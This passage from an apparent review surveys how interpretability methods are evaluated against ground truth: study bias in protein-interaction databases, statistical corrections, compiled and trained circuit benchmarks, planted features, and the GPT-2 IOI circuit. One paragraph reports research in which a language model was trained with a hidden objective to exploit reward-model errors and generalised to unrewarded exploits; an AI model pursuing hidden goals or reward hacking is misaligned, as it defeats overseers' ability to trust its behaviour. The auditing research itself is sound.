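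The new interactions could have been errors, which would also be spread evenly. Rolland and colleagues therefore tested a sample of them with three other assays. The sample passed at about the same rate as well-supported interactions from the literature, and far more often than random pairs. Interactions in the sparse zone passed as often as those in the dense zone. This is strong evidence that part of the literature map was empty largely because of what biologists had chosen to study.

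Rolland and colleagues suggested that the small number of good literature interactions might reflect "inspection biases" in small-scale studies. This appears to be the earliest use of the term in this literature, though there may be an older one. Cusick and colleagues had already written about "study bias" in 2009, and others call it ascertainment bias or literature bias.

### How attention feeds on itself

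Cusick and colleagues argue that researchers tend to return to subjects they have already investigated successfully. In *Dynamics of the discovery process of protein-protein interactions from low content studies*, Wang, Clark and Ma'ayan (2015) looked for signs of this in the discovery dates of 50,478 mammalian interactions, taken from papers published between 1967 and 2013 that reported at most ten each. Discoveries about a given protein tended to come in bursts, and the rate of discovery accelerated for more proteins than in randomly reshuffled data. When the researchers added large-scale studies, the gaps between discoveries looked much like those in random data.

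They also simulated discovery on artificial networks where the true links were known. In the unbiased version, every true link was equally likely to be discovered next. In a biased version, the chance of discovering the link between proteins i and j was proportional to 1 + kᵢ + kⱼ, where k is the number of partners already known for each protein. A protein with nine known partners would then be five times as likely as a protein with one to gain a link to a protein with none (10 against 2). Proteins whose links were discovered at a strongly accelerating rate appeared only in the biased versions, and only when the artificial network itself had a few highly connected proteins. The difference between the versions was also smaller than the effect in the real data, so the simulation supports the idea of self-reinforcing attention but doesn't prove it.

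Repeated examination can also add false entries to a list. Many biologists believed that protein networks follow a power law, in which most proteins have few partners and a few hubs have many. In *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues combined 41,862 studies into a network of 471,693 interactions among 17,865 proteins. The combined network fitted a power law, but among individual studies with at least 200 interactions, about 3.5 times as many failed to fit as fitted. When they merged 300 studies that didn't fit, the merged network fitted in 83% of attempts.

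In these experiments, biologists typically choose one protein as the bait and see which other proteins, the prey, bind to it. The number of times biologists had used each protein as bait also followed a power law. Blumenthal and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, a small rate of false positives is enough to make the observed network follow a power law even if the true network contains no interactions.

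They then simulated that extreme case with 16,777 proteins, real bait counts and one false positive in every 1,700 tests. Each use of a protein as bait adds about ten false partners, so a protein used 50 times gets nearly 500. The simulated network had about as many interactions as the real database and fitted a power law equally well. The real network isn't empty, and it may still contain true hubs. When Blumenthal and colleagues corrected 27 individual studies for unequal numbers of baits and preys, 18 still fitted a power law.

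The same thing could happen to a popular attention head. If a test for relevance gives a false alarm 2% of the time, researchers who test a head on 50 tasks will find one false role for it on average, but if they test it on only one task, they will almost certainly find none.

### Are curated entries more reliable?

Defenders of curated lists can reply that each entry rests on a careful experiment, whereas a systematic screen tests millions of pairs with one imperfect assay. If so, a lopsided list might be worth accepting in return for correct entries.

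Cusick and colleagues checked random samples of curated interactions by rereading the papers behind them. They could substantiate only 25 of 100 yeast interactions that had a single supporting publication, and the curators had recorded 35 of the 100 incorrectly. For human interactions with a single publication, 45% of 160 failed the check. Common errors included the wrong species and the wrong protein, often because two proteins shared a name. They blamed the difficulty of extracting such facts from long papers more than the curators.

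Entries with more support did much better. Of 188 human interactions that had at least two publications and appeared in at least two databases, only 8.5% turned out to be wrong. In laboratory tests, Rolland and colleagues could reproduce interactions with one publication and one method only slightly more often than random pairs, while interactions with several pieces of evidence did significantly better. *An empirical framework for binary interactome mapping* found that interactions from high-throughput yeast two-hybrid screens were more precise than curated interactions with a single publication.

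So the reply holds for curated entries that several studies support, but these are scarce. Cusick and colleagues found that only 25% of the curated yeast interactions they examined, and 15% of the human ones, had more than one publication. Requiring more evidence can also make inspection bias worse. Suppose a component enters the list in the worked example only after two independent examinations. The chance of being listed falls from 80% to 64% for well-studied components and from 10% to 1% for little-studied ones. On average, the list now holds about 26 well-studied components and 0.6 little-studied ones. Method A's measured recall rises to 88% and method B's falls to 50%, even though every entry is more trustworthy.

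Systematic screens have biases of their own. In *Bias tradeoffs in the creation and analysis of protein-protein interaction networks*, Gillis, Ballouz and Pavlidis (2014) describe a trade-off in yeast data. Small studies favour biologically interesting baits. As studies get larger, this bias shrinks, but more of the results come from promiscuous prey proteins, which turn up with many different baits. Gillis and colleagues also found that interactions observed repeatedly were less biased towards proteins with many functions, so requiring replication doesn't increase every kind of bias.

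Curated and high-throughput data can differ greatly on which proteins have the most partners. *Evolutionary and Physiological Importance of Hub Proteins* compared the two kinds of data in yeast and found a rank correlation of 0.37 between the numbers of partners. Only 29% of the proteins in the top tenth were the same in both datasets. The high-throughput data are also biased, because the methods tend to pick up abundant proteins. The screen by Rolland and colleagues also found too few interactions among proteins in cell membranes, a known weakness of the yeast assay. Rolland and colleagues compared four maps on 21 properties of proteins, and every map was biased on at least one.

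Even a large-scale survey can reproduce the literature's bias. Two of the four maps covered the full set of human proteins but still reported interactions mainly among well-studied ones. Rolland and colleagues thought this was probably because the maps' makers had used existing functional annotations. An exhaustive scan of a neural network could have the same bias if researchers kept only the findings that matched known annotations.

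### Correcting by inverse weighting

The weighting in the worked example resembles a standard correction for medical tests. In 1983 the statisticians Colin Begg and Robert Greenes considered tests where doctors confirm the diagnosis for only some patients, usually those who tested positive. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the test flags 80 of them along with 90 healthy people. Doctors biopsy all 170 people who tested positive, but only a tenth of the 830 who tested negative. They would expect to find 2 of the 20 cases the test missed, so the test would seem to catch 80 of 82 cases, or 98%. Counting each of those 2 cases ten times gives the correct figure of 80 out of 100.

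The correction assumes that doctors chose which negative patients to biopsy without using other signs of disease. If they picked the patients who looked sickest, the estimate would be wrong. For components, the correction assumes that the methods find the examined members of each group as easily as the unexamined ones. Every relevant component must also have some chance of being examined, because weighting cannot account for a type of component that never appears on the list.

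The evaluator also has to know how likely each component was to be examined. Oikarinen and colleagues knew the probabilities when they weighted images in their study of neuron descriptions, because they had drawn the sample themselves. For a list compiled from the literature, somebody has to estimate them, and small errors matter. If the evaluator in the worked example puts the probability for little-studied components at 20% instead of 10%, each one counts as 5. Estimated recall is then 60% for method A and 59% for method B, which again puts the worse method ahead.

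Large weights make the result noisy as well. Six little-studied components stand for 60, so one extra hit among them raises a method's estimated recall by 10 percentage points. If the methods succeed independently on each component, the 14-point difference between them has a standard error of about 15 points. The weighted estimates are right on average, but this list is too short to show which method is better.

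### Correcting by matching

Evaluators can also compare only items that researchers have studied equally often, which helps them check whether a method has learned anything beyond popularity. Suppose the model in the worked example also has 900 irrelevant components, 40% of them well studied, the same share as among the relevant ones. A method that ignores the network and scores each component by the number of papers about it then has a true AUROC of 0.5. It gets 0.73 when scored against the curated list, with everything unlisted counted as irrelevant. If the evaluator compares well-studied components only with each other, and little-studied ones only with each other, the AUROC falls back to 0.5.

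*Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements* (Schaefer, Serrano and Andrade-Navarro, 2015) used matching to re-examine a common claim that proteins involved in cancer have unusually many partners. In a database of 122,755 interactions, a protein's number of partners had a correlation of 0.52 with the number of studies that had used it as bait, but only 0.33 with its total number of publications. This suggests that the number of partners recorded for a protein depends more on how often it has been tested for interactions than on how much has been published about it.

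Before any correction, cancer proteins had far more partners than other proteins (p < 10⁻¹⁶). Schaefer and colleagues then replaced each cancer protein with a randomly chosen non-cancer protein that biologists had used as bait about equally often, and repeated this 10,000 times. The cancer proteins still had more partners on average than the matched sets, but the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.0626). Proteins linked to some individual cancers, such as chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, still had unusually many partners.

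Cancer proteins probably do have more partners, although study bias greatly exaggerates the difference in the uncorrected data. When Schaefer and colleagues compared medians instead of means, cancer proteins had significantly more partners (p < 0.01). Rolland and colleagues also found more partners for cancer proteins in their systematic map, where popularity should matter much less.

Matching can also remove part of a real difference. If biologists keep returning to a protein because it turned out to have many partners, comparing it only with other heavily studied proteins means comparing it with other well-connected ones. Matching requires a good measure of how much researchers have studied each item, and Schaefer and colleagues had bait counts for only slightly more than half of the proteins in their database.

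Singer and colleagues used matching to predict future discoveries. They had noticed that newly confirmed interactions mostly joined proteins that were already close together in the network of known interactions, and neither they nor the experts they consulted could find a biological reason for this. So for each pair of proteins further apart, they found a similar pair only two steps apart and used that pair's predicted probability instead. This raised the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.825 when they trained on the 2017 network and predicted the discoveries of 2018 and 2019.

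The gain depended heavily on how Singer and colleagues defined "similar". They got it when they matched pairs by position in the network, but the AUROC dropped to 0.564 when they matched pairs by the proteins' amino acid sequences. Scientists' attention also shaped the discoveries of 2018 and 2019, even if Singer and colleagues thought it mattered less by then, so a better forecast of what scientists will confirm next is only indirect evidence about the true network.

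### Using other evidence

Some researchers look for data that depend less on the literature. *Protein–protein interaction network architecture of human polygenic traits reveals domain-spanning connectivity* checked for study bias by repeating its analysis on physical interactions only, leaving out links inferred from text mining. Genes associated with human traits still had more interactions than random genes. This rules out text mining as the cause, but Schaefer and colleagues found their bias in experimental data, where some proteins are tested more often than others. The polygenic traits paper also used interactions based on structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system. These are a better check insofar as the predictions don't depend on which proteins biologists chose as bait.

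*Orchestra* (2026), a system that proposes genes with regulatory roles in cancer, takes its main answers from mutations found in tumours instead of a curated list. It notes that curated lists favour heavily published genes, while lists based on tumour samples favour genes from well-sampled tumour types. If being well studied were enough to produce the link between its evidence and known cancer genes, the link should also have appeared in the negative control panels, but it did not.

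Another option is to score predictions against later findings. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods shows an improvement* describes a competition to predict what proteins do. It scored methods partly on proteins that had no experimental annotations when the predictions were due and gained some afterwards. This stops methods from copying known answers, but it doesn't remove inspection bias, because the new annotations cover the proteins that biologists decided to study next.

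### Examining a random sample blind

The most direct remedy is to give every component an equal chance of being examined. An evaluator draws components at random from the whole model, including ones that no method flagged, and has researchers test each one by the same procedure. The researchers shouldn't know which methods flagged a component or whether it appears in the literature, because they might otherwise accept weaker evidence for a well-known head than for an obscure one. They also have to record negative results.

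This approach needs no estimate of past attention, but it assumes that the test is accurate. If relevant components are rare, it also needs a large sample. In the model with 100 relevant and 900 irrelevant components, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 relevant ones. The estimated recalls would centre on the true values of 48% and 62%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points each.

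Testing only the components that the methods flagged takes less work. In the worked example, the evaluator could ablate a random 20 of method B's 42 or so unlisted findings. If nearly all of them mattered, method B's measured precision of 33% would clearly be a result of omissions from the list. This test would correct the precision but not the recall, because the sample contains no components that method B missed.

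## Models built with a known mechanism

Researchers can construct a ground truth by building a network around a mechanism they have chosen, instead of searching for the relevant components. They then know what every component does, including which ones do nothing, before they run any interpretability method.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some act on each position separately, as a block of neurons does, while others select positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does.

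The main example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input x a c x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

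Tracr first draws a graph of the program and works out which values each variable can take. It translates each operation separately into a hand-designed attention head or block of neurons (an MLP, or multi-layer perceptron), and then assigns these to layers. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. Finally, Tracr writes out the weights. The example yields four components:

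| Component | What it does | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | Nothing | no |
| MLP 1 | Marks each x | yes |
| Attention 2 | Averages the marks so far | yes |
| MLP 2 | Nothing | no |

The two idle components exist only because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers. The program also fixes the connections, with MLP 1 feeding Attention 2 and Attention 2 feeding the output.

Compiled models look very different from trained ones. Gupta and colleagues note that most weights and activations in compiled models are zero. In the example, each variable has its own labelled dimension, so a researcher could find the mechanism just by looking at the activations.

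Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The example program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. The compressed model seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled model used a separate dimension for each position. The compiler's labels were therefore no longer an exact ground truth for the compressed model.

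### Training a network to follow a circuit

For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer and penalise it whenever its components depart from a chosen circuit. They map each component of a compiled model to a component in the same layer of the new network. The new network has up to four heads per layer, so some of its heads have no counterpart in the compiled model.

The training relies on interchange interventions, which are a form of activation patching. The network runs on a base input b, but one component's activity comes from a run on a source input s. There are three losses:

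interchange loss = Loss(P(b, V ← s), N(b, C ← s))

strictness loss = Loss(y, N(b, U ← s))

behaviour loss = Loss(y, N(b))

P is the compiled model and N is the network being trained. V is a component of P, C is the part of N that V maps to, U is a component of N that corresponds to nothing in P, and y is the correct output for b. The arrow means the activity comes from the run on s.

Suppose input b is `x a c x` and input s is `x a c c`. If the program runs on b but takes the marks from s, it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The interchange loss pushes the network to give the same answer when researchers replace its first MLP's activity on b with that MLP's activity on s, so this MLP has to carry the marks. The strictness loss pushes the network to keep answering 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 when they swap the activity of an unused head in the same way, so that head can't influence the answer. The behaviour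 loss trains the network to solve the task when nothing is swapped.

An earlier method, interchange intervention training, had no strictness loss. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. The mapped component outputs 3x + 2, a second component adds x and a third subtracts x. The second and third cancel out, so the network is always right and swapping the mapped component gives the expected result. But swapping either of the other two alone changes the output, even though both are outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the circuit did affect the output in models trained this way.

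The strict version largely fixed this. In the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues evaluated, swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually almost none. For the models they added later, they swapped random groups of unmapped components together, because one component might otherwise learn to act as a backup for another.

The ground truth is less reliable under interventions other than swaps. A component that always outputs the same number passes every swap test, but setting it to zero can still change the model's answer. In one model, zeroing a component outside the circuit changed every output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true, though researchers also widely regard zero ablation as unreliable.

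They also replaced the activity of all the components outside the circuit with its average, all at the same time. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the task of computing the fraction of x's, it was 0% when an answer had to be within 0.05 of the original. Ablating many components together can push a network into states that never occurred in training. A faithfulness test also ablates the components outside the circuit together, so it could reject the correct circuit.

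### Comparing discovery methods on InterpBench

InterpBench contains 86 models. One implements a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, and the other 85 implement RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs. The other 59 come from TracrBench, a collection that Hannes Thurnherr and Jérémy Scheurer generated with language models in 2024.

Gupta and colleagues compared five ways of finding circuits on 16 of the models. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose ablation has too small an effect. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many, and an edge version does the same for connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, and a variant, EAP-IG, smooths those estimates.

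They scored each method by its AUROC on connections, showed the scores as boxplots and tested the differences between methods. The last column below gives the probability that a randomly chosen AUROC from the first method is higher than one from the second, with ties counting as half.

| Comparison | p-value | First method higher |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC and EAP | 0.00006 | 91% |
| ACDC and node SP | 0.0004 | 74% |
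| ACDC and edge SP | 0.028 | 54% |
| ACDC and EAP-IG | 0.099 | 56% |
| EAP-IG and EAP | 0.0006 | 89% |
| EAP-IG and node SP | 0.001 | 68% |
| EAP-IG and edge SP | 0.31 | 51% |

EAP did worst, and the data don't show whether ACDC or EAP-IG did better. The evidence that ACDC is better than edge SP is weak, because its lead is small and, with ten pairwise tests, a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.005.

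Gupta and colleagues describe their test as a Mann-Whitney U test, which does not account for every method having run on the same models. That test would give a p-value of about 0.7 for a 54% advantage with 16 models. The published values instead fit a paired Wilcoxon test, which is the better choice here.

ACDC's clearer lead over node SP may come partly from how the researchers converted node SP's results from components to connections. They counted a connection as found if node SP kept the components at both ends. Suppose the true circuit is a chain of five components in different layers, with four connections. Node SP could find exactly the right components and still be counted as finding all ten possible connections between them, six of which are false.

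The way the models were built may also have affected the ranking. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap in the validation data gave the right result. They suggest this could explain why EAP and SP, which rely on gradients, did poorly. However, EAP-IG also relies on gradients, and it did well.

### How closely the models resemble trained ones

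To check realism, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same tasks. For the task of computing the fraction of x's, they compared each model's distribution of weights with the ordinary network's using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. It was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the InterpBench version.

InterpBench also ran ACDC at different thresholds, ablated everything ACDC rejected and recorded the accuracy that remained. The accuracies of the InterpBench models correlated at 0.80 with those of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. These checks show that the InterpBench models resemble small networks trained on the same toy tasks, but not that they resemble language models.

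### Grading explanations against the source program

Testing whether a method correctly explains what each component does requires more than a list of the relevant components. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, took correct explanations from the source programs of 84 InterpBench models by tracing 163 components back to the variables they implement. They gave each component a short description and one of five role tags, such as "indicator" for the MLP that marks each x. They left out indirect object identification because a language model might remember the published analysis.

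Their agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and examples of the model's inputs and outputs. For each component, it inspects the activations, proposes a role and writes code to test the proposal, usually by ablation or patching. If the test fails, it can try again, with up to three proposals in total. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade counts. Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four different language models:

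| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task correctly identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always chose the tag "mapper" would be right for 72 of the 163 components (44%).

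In a smaller sample, the three stronger models nearly always based their proposals on what they had observed. They had more trouble designing tests that covered the whole proposal and writing working code. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed.

An agent can give a correct answer without examining the mechanism. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of correct tags fell by 4 to 7 percentage points for three of the models and rose by one point for Qwen. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running the same Claude model as HyVE. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Tests with program-derived answers therefore need a control for what an agent can learn from inputs and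 outputs alone, as in *Pando*.

### Planting features in the data

Researchers can also create a known mechanism through the training data. If a watermark appears only on X-rays of patients with cancer, a network can learn to use the watermark to predict cancer. If it does, a method that highlights the important parts of an input should highlight the watermark.

However, the network may ignore the planted feature. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. Its creators had treated the background as the correct explanation, but a model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the dataset could achieve high accuracy from either the background or the animal alone.

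They solve this by making the original features less informative. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then add the watermark to images whose new label is positive. A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% when r is 0.5. A model with 95% accuracy must therefore be using the watermark. On 200 test images, a model at chance would reach 95% with probability about 10⁻⁴⁴.

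Zhou and colleagues trained 100 bird classifiers with r = 0.5 and five kinds of planted artefact, including watermarks and blurring. About 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all the highlighting should have fallen inside the altered region, but none of the five methods they tested achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its highlighting inside the region when the region covered 40% of the image. Random highlighting would have averaged 40%.

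In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The model classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, so it had to be using the articles. But the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the model's attention, so attention weights were almost useless as an explanation. Models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone did much better. But when the researchers added articles unrelated to the label, these models often selected them too.

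Researchers who work on graph neural networks, which process networks of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule, often attach a small pattern of nodes to a graph and treat it as the reason for the label. Faber and colleagues (2021) make the same objection to this practice in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*: a network may solve the task without using the planted pattern. Suppose the pattern is a house made of five nodes, and only nodes in houses have exactly three neighbours. A network could then recognise some of the houses by counting neighbours. An explanation method that correctly reported this would score lower for leaving out the rest of the house.

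*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) makes a similar argument and adds that a network may be a poor predictor that never learned the intended rule. It also notes that choosing nodes or edges at random can recover the planted explanation in some existing benchmarks, so a good score on those benchmarks is weak evidence that an explanation method works.

The objection is strongest when other features also predict the label. Zhou and colleagues rule this out, but they don't control how the network uses the altered region, so it could recognise a watermark by its colour or by its shape. Planting a feature also doesn't determine which internal components use it. InterpBench's training checks the role of each mapped component, so the objection is much weaker there.

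### Planting an objective in a language model

Researchers have planted objectives in much larger models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. They first taught it about errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that it hadn't been rewarded for exploiting. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. They used SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so their success wasn't a test of interpretability methods alone. Marks and colleagues knew what they had trained the model to do, but not which components did it. This kind of ground truth can be used to check a conclusion about a model's objective, but not to calculate a method's recall over components.

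### Whether the results carry over

The main objection to constructed models is that they are small and artificial, so a method that succeeds on them may fail on a language model. The circuits Khan and colleagues used have about two components on average. Each InterpBench model runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once. Gupta and colleagues didn't evaluate SAEs because their models have too few features for the results to be informative.

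Lindner and colleagues accept much of this and treat tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar". Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in a small model won't give faithful results in a large one. On this view, constructed models are mainly useful for ruling out methods.

That reply holds only if the constructed model is easier in every way that matters to the method. Lindner and colleagues note that some methods might rely on properties that only real models have, and the small gradients in InterpBench may be a case where such a property is missing. A failure is stronger evidence against a method if the method also fails on models built in a different way.

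Khan and colleagues directly tested, on a small scale, whether results carry over to an ordinary language model. They ran HyVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had linked to adding three numbers. Human raters compared HyVE's descriptions with the components' roles, which Khan and colleagues had established through their own interventions.

| | Description score on constructed models | Correct on Llama-3-8B | Partly correct |
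|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Gemini had the best descriptions on the constructed models and by far the worst on Llama, where it often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause. Some Llama components look important but have little effect when ablated. The constructed circuits contain only relevant components, so they gave the agents little practice at recognising such cases. Ten components from one circuit can't establish a general pattern, but the reversal is a good reason not to choose an agent by its score on constructed models alone.

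### The designer's choice of tasks

Building a model with a known mechanism removes inspection bias within that model. The designer knows the role of every component, so the list of relevant components is as likely to include an obscure head as a famous one. Measured precision is also meaningful, because a component missing from the list is irrelevant by design rather than unexamined.

But designers still choose which mechanisms to build, and their choices can decide which method scores higher. Of the 163 components that Khan and colleagues annotated, 120 are MLPs and 43 are attention components. Suppose method A finds 90% of the relevant MLPs and 50% of the relevant attention components, while method B finds 70% and 90%. Method A has the higher recall over the whole benchmark, 79% to 75%. With equal numbers of each type, method B would have the higher recall, 80% to 70%.

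This problem is easier to correct than inspection bias because the designer knows how many components of each type the benchmark contains. An evaluator can report recall separately for each type, or reweight the results to match a particular model, without estimating how often researchers examined each type. But reweighting can't correct for mechanisms that the benchmark leaves out. For example, RASP can't express computations that make a word more or less likely as the next token, which Lindner and colleagues describe as common in the circuits of real language models.

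## Circuits found by hand as the ground truth

A circuit that researchers have already found by hand in a real language model can also serve as ground truth. This avoids the doubts about small artificial networks, but the list of relevant components depends on what the researchers looked for.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

The most widely used circuit of this kind is in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. Kevin Wang and colleagues described it in 2022 in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers usually measure how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John".

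Kevin Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component sends to a particular later component and leaves its other outputs alone. They began with the heads that directly affect the margin, and found some that attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Next they looked for heads that influence where these copying heads attend, and they repeated this step until they reached heads that detect the repeated name. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

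| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about each token to the next position |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
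| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are ablated |

The researchers found the largest class of heads, the backup name movers, only because they ablated the name movers and saw that the model could still do the task. These backups have little direct effect in the intact model, so a study that ablated one head at a time could easily have missed them.

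As a final check, the researchers replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit with its average over prompts that contain three different names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's margin. They left the MLPs running throughout, so the circuit doesn't show which MLPs the task needs.

### From a circuit to an answer key

In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues used published circuits to test ACDC, the search algorithm that later did well on InterpBench. They treated circuit discovery as a classification problem, with components in the published circuit as positives and everything else in the model as negatives. The researcher varies a method's cutoff and plots the share of positives it finds against the share of negatives it wrongly includes. The area under this curve is the AUROC.

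The best-known ACDC result comes from another GPT-2 Small circuit, for the Greater-Than task. The model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. ACDC selected 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Such a match is very unlikely by chance, so it is good evidence that ACDC's findings were correct. It can't show whether ACDC would find relevant connections that the earlier researchers had missed.

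The test assumes that every component outside the published circuit is irrelevant. If 10 of the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit also matter, a method that misses all ten but ranks the 26 listed heads first still gets a perfect AUROC of 1. A better method that ranks all 36 relevant heads first, with the ten unlisted ones at the top, gets only 0.92.

### Recovery scores in recent papers

Researchers still test new methods in this way. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested *IBCircuit*, which adds noise to each head's output and learns how much each head can tolerate before the model's predictions change. The heads that tolerate the least noise form the circuit. Following Conmy and colleagues, they counted heads in the published circuit as positives and all others as negatives, and varied the circuit's size from 10% to 100% of the nodes. IBCircuit had the best ROC curve on IOI but did worse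 than ACDC on Greater-Than. Bian and colleagues suggest that Greater-Than is harder to learn because it has many correct answers. They show the curves without giving AUROC values, so the size of either difference is hard to judge.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used a different count in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small with their software library, CircuitKIT, and compared the 15 highest-ranked components from each method with 15 heads from the published circuit that they treat as canonical. The table also gives two faithfulness scores, one with everything outside the circuit patched from a different prompt and one with it set to zero.

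| Method | Canonical heads found | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | 10 of 15 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP | 9 of 15 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 9 of 15 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| IBCircuit | 5 of 15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 2 of 15 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CD-T | 0 of 15 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

EAP-GP is another gradient method related to EAP-IG. CD-T, or contextual decomposition, splits each activation into a relevant part and a remainder, then follows the relevant part through the network.

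CD-T scored zero partly because of what the IOI researchers chose to study. Twelve of its 15 components are MLPs, which can't count as hits because the canonical list contains only attention heads. CD-T could therefore have scored at most 3 out of 15. Some of those MLPs may be irrelevant to the task, but we can't determine that from the published circuit.

*S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) measures recovery by recall alone. Its method learns whether each head or neuron is unimportant, passes information on or transforms it. This method and several others selected 50, 100, 150 or 200 nodes, and the paper reports the percentage of the published IOI circuit found among them. Wrong selections lower the score only by taking places that correct nodes could have filled. By this measure, only activation patching did about as well as S³martCirc. On a circuit for completing three-letter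 acronyms, S³martCirc recovered four of the eight published heads.

IBCircuit's results differ widely across the three papers. It led on IOI in the paper that introduced it, found a third of the canonical heads in CircuitKIT's test, and produced no usable circuit in GPT-2 in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues let the methods choose among individual neurons as well as heads, and discarded any node that wasn't connected to both the input and the output. Seth and colleagues blame ACDC's low score in CircuitKIT on forcing its set of connections, which can be any size, into a fixed number of nodes. A recovery score therefore depends on the units, the size limit and the conversion rule as well as the method, so scores from different papers aren't comparable even when they use the same published circuit.

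### What the IOI circuit leaves out

GPT-2 Small sometimes gives the wrong name, and a full account of how it does the task should explain those cases too. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether circuits choose the same answer as the model, separately for prompts that the model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong. These are the results on IOI when average activity replaces everything outside the circuit:

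| Circuit | Size | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two candidate names, so random guessing would match the model on half of its errors. The published circuit matches it on 15%, so it gives the right name on most of the prompts where the model fails. This barely affects standard averages because errors are rare. The model made 225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts. EAP-IG may do better partly because its circuit is large, containing a fifth of the model's connections.

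Wrong answers also tend to have small margins, so any small disturbance could change them. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, several of the gaps they had found on multiple-choice science questions shrank. The gap on IOI remained for every circuit they tested.

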